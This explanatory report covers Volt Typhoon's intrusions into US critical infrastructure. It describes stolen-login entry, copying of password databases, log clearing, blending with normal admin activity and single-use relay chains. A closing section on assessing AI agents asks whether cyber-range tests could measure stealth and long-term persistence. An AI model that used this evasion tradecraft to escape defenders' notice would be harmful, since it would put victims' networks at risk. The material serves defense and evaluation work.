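# Living off the land and long pre-positioning in state intrusions such as Volt Typhoon, and how AI assessments could test for them

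## What do "living off the land" and "pre-positioning" mean?

Living off the land means carrying out a computer intrusion with tools already on the victim's systems instead of bringing in malware. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a system so as to be able to disrupt it later, for example in a war. The first is a method and the second a purpose, and an intrusion can involve either without the other. People now mention them together largely because of Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. US agencies have found the group inside the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and have found signs that its access to some of them goes back at least five years.

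### Living off the land

Windows comes with programs that administrators use to add accounts, check disk space, copy files between machines and find out why a server has stopped responding. An intruder who gets into a network can use the same programs, and doing so is called living off the land. NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) attributes the practice to both Russian and Chinese state groups.

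The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2024), other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom explain in a joint guide that built-in tools attract intruders because they are "already deployed and trusted in the environment." A program that ships with the operating system carries a valid digital signature. Security software may assume it is safe, or administrators may have asked for an exception so that their own work does not set off alarms. Intruders also don't have to write custom tools. The method works on Linux, macOS and cloud systems too, but the agencies' investigators mostly see it on Windows because most offices run Windows.

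Living off the land is hard to detect because intruders use the same tools as legitimate staff. A support technician may use a built-in Windows tool several times a day to list a computer's drives and check how much room is left on them. The tool reports each drive's letter, size, free space and file system, and does not require administrator's rights. CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land* (2023) records that Volt Typhoon's operators ran the same query on machines they had broken into. The technician wants to know whether a disk is full, while the intruder is presumably getting to know the machine, but the program, its output and any log entry look the same for both. CISA and its partners therefore warn that many of the signs they list also appear in legitimate administration, so a match alone does not prove an intrusion.

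Context can separate the two, such as whether an account usually does this, from this machine, at this time of day. To judge that, a defender needs a baseline, a record of normal activity on the network against which unusual activity stands out. Many organizations have none, as CISA learned partly through its red teams, staff who attack a network to test its defenses. Even a well-run organization has to find a small amount of hostile activity in a very large volume of logs, and much of the innocent activity looks suspicious. For example, vulnerability scanners and automated maintenance accounts do highly privileged, odd-looking things all day.

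Living off the land is a matter of degree. Microsoft (2023) found that Volt Typhoon relied on it "almost exclusively" once inside a network, but in rare cases also used customized versions of openly available hacking tools. Microsoft published 19 file fingerprints, which defenders can use to search for known malicious programs. All 19 belonged to versions of a single program for relaying traffic. CISA and its partners list a few more imported tools, including Mimikatz, a well-known program for stealing passwords. But where the operators used only Windows' own programs, there was no foreign file to fingerprint.

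### Pre-positioning, espionage and ransomware

Spies break into a network to take information out of it. Criminals who use ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, must eventually reveal themselves to demand payment. A pre-positioned intruder wants the access itself rather than documents or money, and that access keeps its value only as long as the victim doesn't find it.

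These purposes lead intruders to work at different speeds. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that criminal groups in 2025 sought immediate impact and tried to stop their victims from recovering, while sophisticated espionage groups sought "extreme persistence." So a long, quiet stay distinguishes pre-positioning from ransomware but not from spying. To tell pre-positioning from spying, investigators have to look at which victims the intruders chose and what they did once inside.

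US agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon did not fit the usual pattern of espionage. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory that CISA published in February 2024, describes operators who stole passwords, studied the network and then did very little except return over the years to check that their access still worked and steal new passwords. Security companies had also reported that the group explored networks without taking data. The agencies stated with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services. A press release carried by the US Transportation Security Administration described this as part of a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage toward pre-positioning.

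Espionage and pre-positioning can be hard to tell apart in practice, because spies and saboteurs can use the same stolen passwords and the same knowledge of a utility's network. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that Volt Typhoon seemed to intend both espionage and lasting access, and analysts still disagree about the group's purpose.

### Terms for the network and the intruder

Information technology (IT) here means an organization's office systems, such as email, file servers and staff laptops. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. A power company has both, and they are often partly connected. The compromises that US agencies have confirmed were mainly in IT networks, but the harm they fear would come through OT.

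An edge device is a router, firewall, VPN gateway or similar machine that sits between a network and the internet. (A VPN, or virtual private network, is an encrypted connection that lets staff reach the office network from outside.) Edge devices have to face the internet to work, and Mandiant (2026) notes that they typically lack the monitoring data that defenders collect from ordinary computers. Volt Typhoon enters organizations through their own edge devices. It also takes over routers belonging to unrelated homes and small offices and builds them into a relay network, a set of compromised devices through which operators pass traffic to hide its origin.

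A valid account is a real user's or administrator's login that an intruder has stolen and uses. Microsoft observed that Volt Typhoon mostly got into compromised systems by signing in, just as authorized users do. To remove an intruder who uses stolen logins and no malicious programs, the victim has to close or change every stolen login, and there may be a great many.

Operational security means the practices operators use to avoid being noticed, traced or identified. Before breaking in, Volt Typhoon studied how a target's staff normally behaved, and CISA and its partners suspect that in some cases the operators avoided using stolen logins outside working hours, when a sign-in might have looked strange. That restraint is also an example of environment-specific tradecraft, which means adapting methods to what is normal in a particular network. In a control room with a night shift, for example,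 a midnight login would be unremarkable.

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access and its discovery. Mandiant reported a median of 14 days across the incidents it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Five years is about 130 times the 2025 median. The median probably understates how long intruders go undetected, because it includes only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

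### The kill chain and ATT&CK

Defenders commonly describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a model that divides it into successive phases, from reconnaissance to the final effect. The term comes from military targeting. Three analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it to computer networks and defined seven phases:

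1. Reconnaissance: choosing and researching a target.
2. Weaponization: packaging a remote-control program with code that exploits a software flaw.
3. Delivery: getting the package to the victim, at that time mostly by email attachment, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs.
5. Installation: a hidden program gives the intruder a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: that program contacts a server outside, and a human operator takes over.
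7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what it came for, typically stealing data.

The model appeals to defenders because an intruder has to get through every phase, so blocking any one of them stops the intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues added that intruders reuse tools and infrastructure because building everything anew each time would be too expensive. A defender who records the traces of one attempt can therefore recognize the next, even if it exploits a previously unknown software flaw.

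Living off the land weakens the part of that argument that relies on recognizable tools, because an intruder who uses Windows' own programs leaves traces that every Windows network already contains. The fifth phase also fits badly, because it assumes an installed program, while Volt Typhoon mainly uses valid accounts. With pre-positioning, the seventh phase may come years later or never. The central insight still holds, because the operators have to get in somewhere, obtain logins and move around, and each of those steps gives defenders a chance to catch them.

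For finer detail, defenders use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behavior that the US nonprofit MITRE began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the reason for an action, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique as a way of achieving that goal, such as extracting credentials from a computer's memory. The use of valid accounts has its own entry. The section on company networks and cloud systems now holds 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates - October 2026*.

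MITRE regards ATT&CK and the kill chain as complementary. The kill chain's phases come in a fixed order, while ATT&CK's tactics have no set order, and an intrusion need not involve all of them. ATT&CK therefore works well for describing intruders who return to the same network for years and repeat some steps many times.

The 2024 advisory lists much of Volt Typhoon's behavior under "Defense Evasion," a tactic that MITRE split into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026, according to its *Updates - April 2026*. Living off the land belongs mostly under "Stealth," which MITRE defines as blending in with legitimate activity while leaving the defender's systems intact.

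### Volt Typhoon

Security companies each use their own names for the groups they track, so one group ends up with several. The 2024 advisory lists six other names for Volt Typhoon: Vanguard Panda, BRONZE SILHOUETTE, Dev-0391, UNC3236, Voltzite and Insidious Taurus. MITRE's *Volt Typhoon* (2023), a catalogue entry last revised in July 2026, adds DazedToad. In *Major Cyber Incident*, a profile for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, Bamber and Shelley (2026) add Redfly and Storm-0391 and treat the campaign as ongoing.

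The public learned of the group on May 24, 2023, when Microsoft reported that Volt Typhoon had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted critical infrastructure in Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific with large military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. The affected organizations were in the communications, manufacturing, utilities, transportation, construction, maritime, government, information technology and education sectors. Microsoft judged, with moderate confidence, that the group was developing the means to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. On the same day, US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the first joint advisory on the group, mainly a guide to hunting for its traces.

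The second advisory came out on February 7, 2024, with the guide to living off the land. By then CISA, the NSA and the FBI had worked on actual break-ins, and they confirmed compromises at multiple organizations, primarily in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. The victims were in the continental United States and elsewhere, including Guam, and some were small organizations with little capacity for security. The agencies also reported signs of footholds at least five years old in this advisory. That would put the earliest in early 2019 or before, so the mid-2021 date is best read as the start of what Microsoft could see. Nobody has published a full count of victims. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in the release carried by TSA that the cases found so far were "likely the tip of the iceberg."

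### Why this matters for testing AI agents

An AI agent here is a language model that can run programs and pursue a goal over many steps. A natural way to measure its hacking ability is to put it in a cyber range, a simulated network where people can test attacks without harm, and see whether it reaches a goal such as a protected file or control of the main server. This doesn't measure whether anyone would have noticed the attack. Two agents that reach the server get the same score, even if one sets off hundreds of alerts and the other sets off none. In a real utility, defenders might remove the first agent within hours, while the second might still be there five years later.

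The gap is even wider for pre-positioning, because it has no fixed end point. Success means still having access next month, so a test that ends when the agent captures its target ends at about the point where Volt Typhoon's long effort to keep its access begins.

Adding a count of alerts would help, but a low count could mean either that the agent hid well or that the network was poorly monitored. CISA reports that its red teams frequently live off the land using publicly known techniques and that network defenders rarely detect them, so an agent may go unnoticed without any special skill at hiding. To test its stealth, the assessor needs a network with ordinary activity to blend into, a baseline of that activity, and a competent defender looking for deviations from it.

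## How does a Volt Typhoon intrusion proceed from first entry to lasting access?

Volt Typhoon's intrusions mostly follow one pattern. The operators research an organization, break in through an edge device, obtain an administrator's login and use it to reach the server that holds everyone's passwords. They copy the passwords, look for a way into the operational technology (OT), and return from time to time to update their copy. The February 2024 advisory from CISA and its partners describes this pattern in eight steps. The agencies combined evidence from several break-ins, so an individual victim may not have gone through all the steps in that order.

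### Research on the organization and its staff

The operators first learn how the target has laid out its network, what security measures it has, how its users normally behave and who runs its systems. CISA found that they search the web, including the victim's own site, especially for information on key network and IT administrators. Security companies have also reported that the operators use FOFA, Shodan and Censys, search engines that catalogue devices reachable from the internet.

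This reconnaissance leaves almost no evidence for the victim to find, because a Shodan query searches Shodan's own database without contacting the target, and a visit to a utility's staff page looks like any other visit.

The operators continue their research after the break-in. In some cases they went after the personal email accounts of network and IT staff, which employers don't normally monitor. In one intrusion they opened a remote session on a network administrator's workstation to get the person's Chrome browsing history. Their first attempt failed and left an error in the log. About four months later they returned for the same person's saved passwords and the key that decrypts them. CISA believes the group wanted such browser data partly to find personal email addresses and partly to learn of planned network changes that might cut off its access.

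### Entry through an edge device

The operators get in through a flaw in a machine that faces the internet. CISA lists products from Fortinet, Ivanti, NETGEAR, Citrix and Cisco among their usual targets. They often use attack code published by others for a known flaw, which works only on victims who haven't installed the fix. They can also find and exploit zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet.

In one confirmed case, Volt Typhoon probably got in through a Fortinet firewall that the victim had not updated. Investigators found signs of a buffer overflow in the crash logs of the firewall's VPN service. In this kind of attack, the attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites neighboring memory, which can make the program run the attacker's code. Crash logs are easy to overlook because software also crashes when no one is attacking it.

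Once in, the operators often connect through the victim's own VPN, so the log shows a successful login among those of employees working from home. The source address might look odd, which is one reason the group sends its traffic through a relay network.

Intruders also get in through systems other than edge devices. Secureworks' *Chinese Cyberespionage Group BRONZE SILHOUETTE Targets U.S. Government and Defense Organizations* describes three intrusions that the security company investigated in 2021 and 2022. In June 2021 the operators used a domain administrator's login to enter a Citrix remote-access system that required no second proof of identity. Secureworks could not establish how they had obtained the login. In the other two cases they probably exploited flaws in internet-facing management software, a self-service password reset product in one and a network monitor in the other. Such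 servers are useful to an intruder for much the same reason as a firewall, because outsiders can reach them and they have trusted access to the machines inside.

### From the device to an administrator's account

Most offices that run Windows manage it through Active Directory, a central directory of users, machines and permissions. The machines in the directory form a domain, and the servers that hold the directory are called domain controllers. An employee signs in once, and a domain controller confirms the person's identity to the other machines. A domain administrator can change nearly anything on any machine in the domain.

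A firewall that runs a VPN often has its own directory account so it can check remote staff's logins. Microsoft found that the operators extracted the login for such an account from the Fortinet device and tried it on other machines. In one case described by CISA, a Fortinet device improperly held a domain administrator's login, so whoever broke into it could control the whole domain without exploiting anything else. When the operators find no such login, they often exploit flaws in the operating system or network services to gain administrator rights.

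Using a stolen device login leaves a series of sign-ins by the device's account. That account normally contacts the directory all day, so more activity from it does not stand out. A sign-in from it to a file server would look strange only to a defender who knew what the account was for.

### Moving and looking around

With an administrator's login, the operators move between machines mainly through Remote Desktop, a Windows feature that lets a user see and control one computer from another. Administrators use it constantly to work on remote servers. Windows records when each session starts, disconnects, resumes and ends, and under which account. It accurately records an intruder's session under the administrator's account, but these entries don't show that someone else was using the account.

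The operators may also have tried to reach one victim's cloud systems. CISA describes unusual attempts to sign in to the victim's Microsoft Azure account while the group was in its network, possibly with passwords from the stolen directory. Investigators found failed sign-ins but could not tie them to Volt Typhoon.

At this stage the operators need to know which machines exist, what each one does and who uses it. CISA names 20 tools they have used to find this out, nearly all of them part of Windows. These tools list running programs, open network connections, user accounts and the people currently signed in. At one victim the operators also tried to scan the network with a commercial scanner, which did not come with Windows but was already normal on that network because the administrators had installed it for their own work.

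The operators take a particular interest in the Windows security log, which records every successful sign-in. They have extracted these records for chosen users and periods. Investigators also found a script that gathered a day's sign-ins from all of a victim's domain controllers and separated those made at the keyboard from those made remotely. From these records, which a defender would also use to look for an intruder, the operators can learn which administrators use which machines and at what hours. This amounts to a baseline of normal activity, which many victims never compiled for themselves.

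Investigators learned some of this from the command history kept by PowerShell, a Windows tool for typing commands and running scripts. It shows that the operators misspelled two common commands and once opened the help page for the Windows command that deletes files. Microsoft also saw them adjust commands and repeat them several times. So people did at least part of the work by typing commands by hand and working out what to do as they went.

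### Copying the password database

Every domain controller keeps a database of the domain's accounts, with usernames, group memberships and password hashes. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The server can check a password without storing it, by hashing what the user typed and comparing the result with the stored hash.

To copy the database, the operators need administrator's rights on a domain controller. Windows blocks direct access to the file while the server is running, but it can also take a snapshot of the whole disk for backup software, and the copy of the file in the snapshot isn't locked. The operators have often copied the database from such a snapshot, together with the part of the system's settings that holds the keys to decrypt it. Microsoft also observed them using a Windows feature meant for setting up additional domain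 controllers. It creates an installation package that contains the usernames and hashes, and the operators created one and took it.

Both methods use functions that Microsoft built for administrators, and both leave entries in the log of database activity. CISA recommends checking that log because its entries stay on a machine longer than those in the security log. Backups and server installations can produce similar entries, so an investigator has to look at the details. For example, a new copy of the password database in a temporary folder is hard to explain as maintenance.

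Secureworks found that in the June 2021 intrusion, the operators obtained the database after only 90 minutes inside the network. They compressed it into password-protected archives, gave the archives an image file extension and then deleted their working files.

The operators then probably crack the hashes on their own computers. They hash possible passwords and check whether any result matches a stolen hash. The candidates may come from a list of likely words or from trying every combination of characters, and tables of precomputed hashes can speed up the search. Because they have the database, they can guess as often as their hardware allows without the victim seeing it. If they guessed on the victim's network instead, each wrong guess would leave a record of a failed sign-in, and the system would usually lock the account after a few.

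How well this works depends on how strong the passwords are. CISA recommends at least 15 characters. With the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard, going from 8 random characters to 15 multiplies the number of combinations by 95<sup>7</sup>, or about 70 trillion. Most people's passwords are not random, though, and trying a list of likely words finds many of them far sooner than trying every combination. Some Windows sign-in methods can also be made to accept the hash in place of the password. CISA thinks the group may be capable of exploiting this, so it may be able to use a hash even when it cannot crack the password.

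### Why the passwords make malware largely unnecessary

Intruders usually install malware so that they can get back in, control a machine remotely and spread to others. An intruder who has the whole domain's passwords can do all of this without malware. They can get back in through the VPN, control the machine they want through Remote Desktop, and use administrator rights to reach the rest of the network. The victim can't simply switch these services off, because its own staff use them.

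Stolen passwords are also harder to get rid of than a malicious program, since the victim has to change every one of them. Microsoft noted that the operators could use cracked passwords to regain access to an organization after losing it.

For this reason, CISA tells any organization that finds signs of the group to assume the entire domain is compromised and to reset every user's password. This includes the password of an account that no person uses, whose key protects the digital tickets that machines in a domain accept as proof of identity. Administrators have to reset that password twice because Windows keeps the previous one as well as the current one.

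Stolen passwords alone do not get the operators past logins that require a physical security key. A stolen password database also loses value over time as employees join, leave or change their passwords.

### Return visits

The operators deal with this by stealing the database again. They probably took it from three domain controllers at one victim over four years, and they took it twice in nine months from another. CISA adds that a security company saw them collect passwords from a further victim at regular intervals. Between visits they did very little. On each visit they need a login that still works, and they leave the same traces as before: a sign-in, a remote session and some log entries about the database. Because the visits are months apart, a defender who notices one has little to connect it to.

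The operators also remove evidence selectively, by clearing event logs and deleting files they created. Windows records an event whenever someone clears its security log, and CISA advises defenders to investigate every such event because administrators rarely have reason to clear the log.

CrowdStrike's *Business as Usual*, a 2023 account of an intrusion that the security company interrupted, describes a web server whose access log was blank for the first 12 hours of one day. The investigators used the gap to work out where to look. The operators had deleted their hostile scripts but missed the copies that the server software had automatically made in another folder.

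### Toward the control systems

Some OT machines belong to the same domain as the office computers, so the stolen database also contains logins for them. CISA found that in some cases the operators could have used these logins to enter OT systems. The operators also tested whether OT machines still accepted the manufacturers' default passwords. Either kind of sign-in could pass for maintenance, particularly at a site where outside contractors look after the equipment. In one confirmed compromise, the operators moved onto a control system and were in a position to reach a second.

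The advisory's most complete account of a single victim describes an organization in the water and wastewater sector. CISA does not name the organization or explain how the operators first got in, and it gives durations instead of calendar dates. After gaining access, the operators connected to the VPN with an administrator's login and used the same login to open a Remote Desktop session. They reached four servers over nine months.

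| Server | Its normal purpose | What the operators did there |
|---|---|---|
| File server | Holds shared documents | Searched it, collected files and took them out |
| Domain controller | Holds the directory and its password hashes | Obtained logins for the domain |
| Oracle management server | Lets administrators supervise Oracle databases and other software | CISA reports only that they reached it |
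| VMware vCenter server | Controls virtual machines, simulated computers that share physical hardware | Looked through saved connections to other systems |

According to the advisory, the operators packed sensitive files from the file server into several compressed archives and probably sent them out over the protocol that Windows uses for ordinary file sharing. The files included diagrams and documentation for relays, switchgear and SCADA systems, which staff use to supervise and control equipment across many sites. An outsider would need such documents to understand what a given switch does. Employees also open and copy them in the course of their work.

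The vCenter server was next to the OT and had PuTTY on it, a free program that administrators use to open text-based connections to other machines and that can save the details of each connection for reuse. The operators listed the saved connections, which potentially included water treatment plants, water wells, an electrical substation, other OT systems and network security devices. CISA also mentions passwords for intermediary servers that were stored in readable form, and concludes that the operators may have been able to get into the systems on the list. They had therefore found a likely route to the pumps and wells, but CISA does not report that they opened any of the connections.

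If the utility had been reading its logs during those nine months, it would have seen an administrator's account connect from outside, work on four servers and copy some engineering documents. None of these actions is unusual on its own. The utility would have had a better chance of noticing the intrusion by considering them together, or by asking the administrator, who could have said that someone else was using the account.

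### How the operators adapt to each victim

CISA reports that Volt Typhoon tailors its methods to each victim but typically repeats the same pattern. These claims are consistent if the order of the steps stays roughly constant while the details change.

The agencies suspect, for example, that the operators sometimes kept to a victim's local working hours. They could work these out from sign-in records, which show when each administrator is normally active, and from the time zone set on the victim's system, which they have also looked up.

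The operators also choose names that suit the machine they are on. In September 2021, Secureworks found a Windows program for exporting directory data on a server running ADSelfService Plus. The operators had renamed the program ADSSPlus. CrowdStrike found a hostile page on a server running the same product. The page used the product's name as its title and linked to the manufacturer's real help pages. When the operators took the password database in June 2021, they sent it to a hacked server at another organization in the victim's industry. Traffic between two such organizations would probably attract less attention than traffic to an unknown address abroad.

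By the time CrowdStrike noticed the intrusion it describes, the operators knew the network well. They typed commands in rapid succession and already had working logins and the names and addresses of internal machines. CISA's account, by contrast, describes misspellings and the use of help pages. The difference may come from the individual operators or from how long they had been in the network.

The operators set off an alert even though they knew the network. Their commands were ordinary ones for exploring a network, but they came from the web server software, which does not need to explore a network. To blend in, the operators have to choose a tool that belongs on the network and run it from an account and a program that would plausibly use it.

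### Where "no malware" is inaccurate

A March 2024 fact sheet from US agencies and their partners, available from the FBI's internet crime center (IC3), states that Volt Typhoon "does not rely on malware to maintain access to networks." The group does use some malware, though people often shorten this statement to the claim that it uses none.

CISA's *MAR-10448362-1.v1 Volt Typhoon*, published alongside the advisory, analyzes three files from one critical infrastructure victim. Two of them are built on Fast Reverse Proxy, the openly available program behind the 19 file fingerprints that Microsoft published in 2023. A reverse proxy makes the compromised machine open a connection to the operators' server, and the operators send instructions back through it. This helps because firewalls generally block unsolicited incoming connections but allow many outgoing ones. One of the two programs can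 also locate servers hidden behind a firewall, and it deploys only after receiving a specially formed message from the operators' server.

The third file is ScanLine, a small, publicly available port scanner from Foundstone that checks which network services a machine offers. All three files had been compressed with a common packing program, which changes a file's contents and can make the file harder for security software to recognize.

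Antivirus products now recognize these files. CISA's *Malware Analysis Report 10448362.c1.v2* (revised May 2024) lists their results for one of the proxy programs, and three of the listed products give it a name that includes "Volt". Their makers presumably chose the name after the link to the group was known, so the results are weak evidence of whether the same products would have caught the file when the operators installed it.

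At the same victim, the operators combined an imported tool with a built-in one. They used a standard Windows function to make the victim's network-monitoring server relay traffic for their reverse proxies.

CISA found several other tools that the operators had brought into various victims' networks. Besides the password-stealing program Mimikatz, the operators brought an outdated copy of a genuine Windows component, which they used to extract password hashes from a domain controller's memory. They also ran a free forensic tool that copies everything in a computer's memory, probably to search it for passwords. Another domain controller held a file of recorded keystrokes and window titles, which suggests a keylogger, although CISA does not identify the program that wrote the file.

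The security companies' cases fit the "no malware" description least well. Secureworks found web shells in all three of its investigations. These are scripts left on a web server that let an intruder run commands by requesting a web page. In the June 2022 investigation, file dates suggested that the operators had been in the network since May 2021. CrowdStrike found a web shell that had been in place for almost six months before the victim installed CrowdStrike's software. The operators had also replaced part of the web server software with an altered copy containing another hidden web shell, and had changed the file's date so that it seemed untouched. CrowdStrike judged, with moderate confidence, that they reserved this second method for especially valuable targets.

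Secureworks concluded that the group favors web shells for keeping its access, whereas CISA found that it relies primarily on valid accounts. Secureworks' cases date from 2021 and 2022, and it describes the group's targets as US government and defense organizations, while CISA and its partners worked on critical infrastructure. The group may use different methods for different targets, or may have changed its methods over time. The evidence probably also overrepresents web shells, because investigators can find a web shell file months later, while an intruder who came back with a valid password may have left only a login record that the victim has since deleted.

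## How do the operators hide where their traffic comes from?

A stolen password can get an operator through a victim's VPN, but the VPN still records the internet address of the connection. Volt Typhoon passes its traffic through a relay network of hacked devices, so the victim sees only the address of the last one. In 2022 and 2023, one of its main relay networks was a large set of old routers. It has since relied more on routes it sets up for a single operation, uses for a few hours and abandons.

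### Why a nearby home router attracts little attention

Suppose a water utility in Texas lets its staff work from home. Its VPN log is full of addresses that belong to local broadband customers, so an administrator's login from another such address looks normal. If the same login came from another continent, the firewall might block it because of the country, or someone might notice that the administrator had apparently travelled there overnight.

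Lumen, a US company that operates a large internet network, has pointed out that hacked home devices defeat several common defenses. Geofencing blocks connections from chosen countries or regions, so it doesn't stop traffic from a hacked device nearby. Reputation systems judge an address by its past behavior, and a household's router usually has a clean record. Spreading the work over many addresses also makes each one less likely to end up on a blocklist. The utility could block all home broadband addresses, but that would lock out its own staff when they work from home.

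*Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), a joint warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in nine other countries, describes how these networks are usually laid out. The operator connects to an entry node, typically a rented server, and several hacked devices relay the traffic to an exit node, usually in the same region as the target. An investigator who starts from the victim's log therefore finds a householder who knows nothing about the intrusion. Tracing the traffic further back requires records from each device in turn, but the devices may be in several countries, and a home router may not have kept any records.

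Operators use these networks in every phase of the kill chain, from scanning for targets to taking data out. According to the NCSC, they also use the networks for ordinary browsing, so even a visit to a utility's staff page may not come from a Chinese address.

### Why old routers are easy to take over

Manufacturers eventually stop issuing security updates for a router, which is then considered "end of life." The router still works, so its owner has little reason to replace it. But any flaw found after updates stop stays open, and published attack code keeps working for as long as the router is plugged in. The Justice Department found that the vast majority of routers in Volt Typhoon's best-known relay network were end-of-life Cisco and NetGear models.

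Like other edge devices, routers face the internet and get little monitoring. The problem extends beyond households to major organizations, where Lumen's researchers noted that end-of-life routers were still widely deployed, according to SecurityWeek.

### The KV botnet, its disruption and JDY

Several Chinese state groups, most notably Volt Typhoon, used the KV-botnet, a set of hacked devices under common control. It consisted of thousands of routers and firewalls in small offices and homes. One part, the KV cluster, carried the operators' traffic. Another, the JDY cluster, scanned the internet for possible targets. *Routers Roasting on an Open Firewall*, published in December 2023 by Lumen's research unit, Black Lotus Labs, reports that the botnet was active by February 2022.

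Lumen (2023) blocked traffic to the botnet's infrastructure across its own network. The US government got a court's permission to disrupt the botnet and acted against the infected routers between late 2023 and early 2024. Courts have allowed US agents to enter privately owned devices and delete malware that Chinese and Russian hackers had installed, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*. However, deleting malware doesn't fix the flaw that let it in, and end-of-life routers won't get an update to fix it.

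The operators reacted quickly to the first report. Lumen's *KV-botnet* records significant changes in the behavior of some control servers within weeks. SecurityScorecard, a security ratings company, later found that the botnet had re-emerged with the same core infrastructure and techniques, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet*. In 2026 Lumen judged that the KV cluster had become largely defunct and that JDY had survived. Both accounts could be right if the botnet that came back was mainly JDY, the part used for scanning.

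JDY shrank to about 650 devices in January 2024, but Lumen reported in June 2026 that it had grown to more than 1,500, most of them in the United States. It had once consisted of only two Cisco router models, but by then it also included devices from Ubiquiti, DrayTek, Linksys, Hikvision and other makers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that JDY's operators are suspected of offering it to various hacking groups while doing their own reconnaissance.

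JDY records which products and versions are running at which addresses and sends the results to central servers, but it does not break into its targets. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the US military and associated organizations. When a new flaw in Fortinet equipment became public, JDY immediately scanned for more Fortinet devices. A list of who runs the flawed product is most useful in the days before everyone has installed the fix, and Lumen found that JDY often supplies such data within hours.

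### Silent Train

Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026), a Black Lotus Labs report of October 28, describes a different way of hiding: a system of relays, which Lumen calls Silent Train, that Volt Typhoon has used since at least November 2023. The operators break into home routers, internet-connected gadgets and business equipment as they need them, rather than keeping a standing pool of infected devices. They link the devices into a chain, use the chain against a carefully chosen target, and clean up afterwards.

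The CyberScoop article *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports the main figures from Michael Horka, the lead researcher. The operators could build a new chain from different devices in less than two minutes. Sessions averaged roughly four hours, but dwell time can be longer because an operator with stolen logins can come back. Volt Typhoon exploited more than 27 classes of device in these operations and consistently kept particular types for particular positions in the chain, which Horka compared to "an organized inventory of capabilities."

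The journalist Zetter (2026) reports in *Silent Train* that the operators use each chain once, against one target. They build a new chain even to return to the same victim. This deprives defenders of one of their best methods, in which a victim publishes the intruder's addresses and others search their logs for them. Two victims could compare logs and find no address in common, and by the time an address reached a blocklist, the operators would have stopped using it.

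An operator who can replace a whole route in two minutes largely avoids the expense and effort that, according to Hutchins and colleagues, make intruders reuse their infrastructure. But each type of device still has a fixed role, and researchers can follow that pattern from one chain to the next.

In several cases, the operators also erased or altered logs and other evidence on the victims' own systems (Zorz, 2026, *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*). A victim that keeps copies of its logs on a separate machine has a better chance of reconstructing what the operators did.

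Over three years, Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications companies, government bodies, defense contractors, satellite operators, universities with military ties, and organizations in water, energy, transport and emergency services. Hawaii, California and Texas came up most often, a pattern Lumen connects with American military operations in the Indo-Pacific. Energy Department facilities were also affected, according to unnamed sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

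### Why the operators went after management platforms

Some of the notifications led to investigations at the victims, which uncovered zero-days. Lumen counts five zero-day campaigns, four confirmed and one likely, all against products that let a few administrators run many machines from one place.

| Product | What it manages | When the flaw became public |
|---|---|---|
| Versa Director | Connections between an organization's sites | August 2024 |
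| N-able N-central | Customers' computers, on behalf of IT service companies | August 2025 (two flaws) |
| Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN | Connections between an organization's sites | February 2026 |
| VeloCloud Orchestrator | Connections between an organization's sites | 2026 |
| Quest KACE | An organization's computers | Unconfirmed; possibly an unknown flaw |

The operators also used Silent Train against products from Fortinet, Ivanti, Palo Alto Networks and others, but Lumen couldn't always tell whether they exploited known or unknown flaws in these products.

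A management platform already has a list of the organization's machines and permission to control them, so an intruder who takes it over can skip most of the work of finding administrators, identifying important servers and moving from one to the next. By contrast, in the water utility break-in that CISA described, the operators spent nine months moving between four servers, and each sign-in gave the victim a chance to notice them. Lumen's researchers add that taking over a management platform leaves less forensic evidence.

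If the platform belongs to an IT service company, the intruder may also reach that company's customers. Zetter suggests this is why such companies appear among the victims.

Once inside, the operators harvested logins and used the platforms' own features to control computers and transfer files. This was living off the land through an administrator's console instead of Windows' built-in programs. They also ran web shells only in the server's memory, which left no file on disk for an investigator to find months later.

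### What Lumen can and cannot see

Lumen carries other organizations' traffic, so it can watch how devices communicate without access to them. New attack infrastructure has no reputation yet, so Lumen's researchers look for patterns of behavior, such as how the infrastructure communicates, how quickly its operators create and abandon it, and how it adapts when someone blocks part of it. That approach suits Silent Train, where a list of bad addresses goes out of date within hours.

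Lumen presumably misses connections that never cross its network, and traffic alone doesn't reveal what an operator did on a server. Lumen learned those details by investigating with partners after the break-ins. Horka told Kapko that the observations are not "a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity." The hundreds of notifications therefore show only how many organizations Lumen warned. There could be many more victims, and the count doesn't show how far the operators got in each case.

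Lumen also sells security services and recommends them in its reports, so it benefits if readers think the threat is serious and that Lumen has an unusually good view of it. Lumen is the only source for the two-minute and four-hour figures. But its record is a reason to take them seriously, because the US government acted against the KV botnet after Lumen exposed it.

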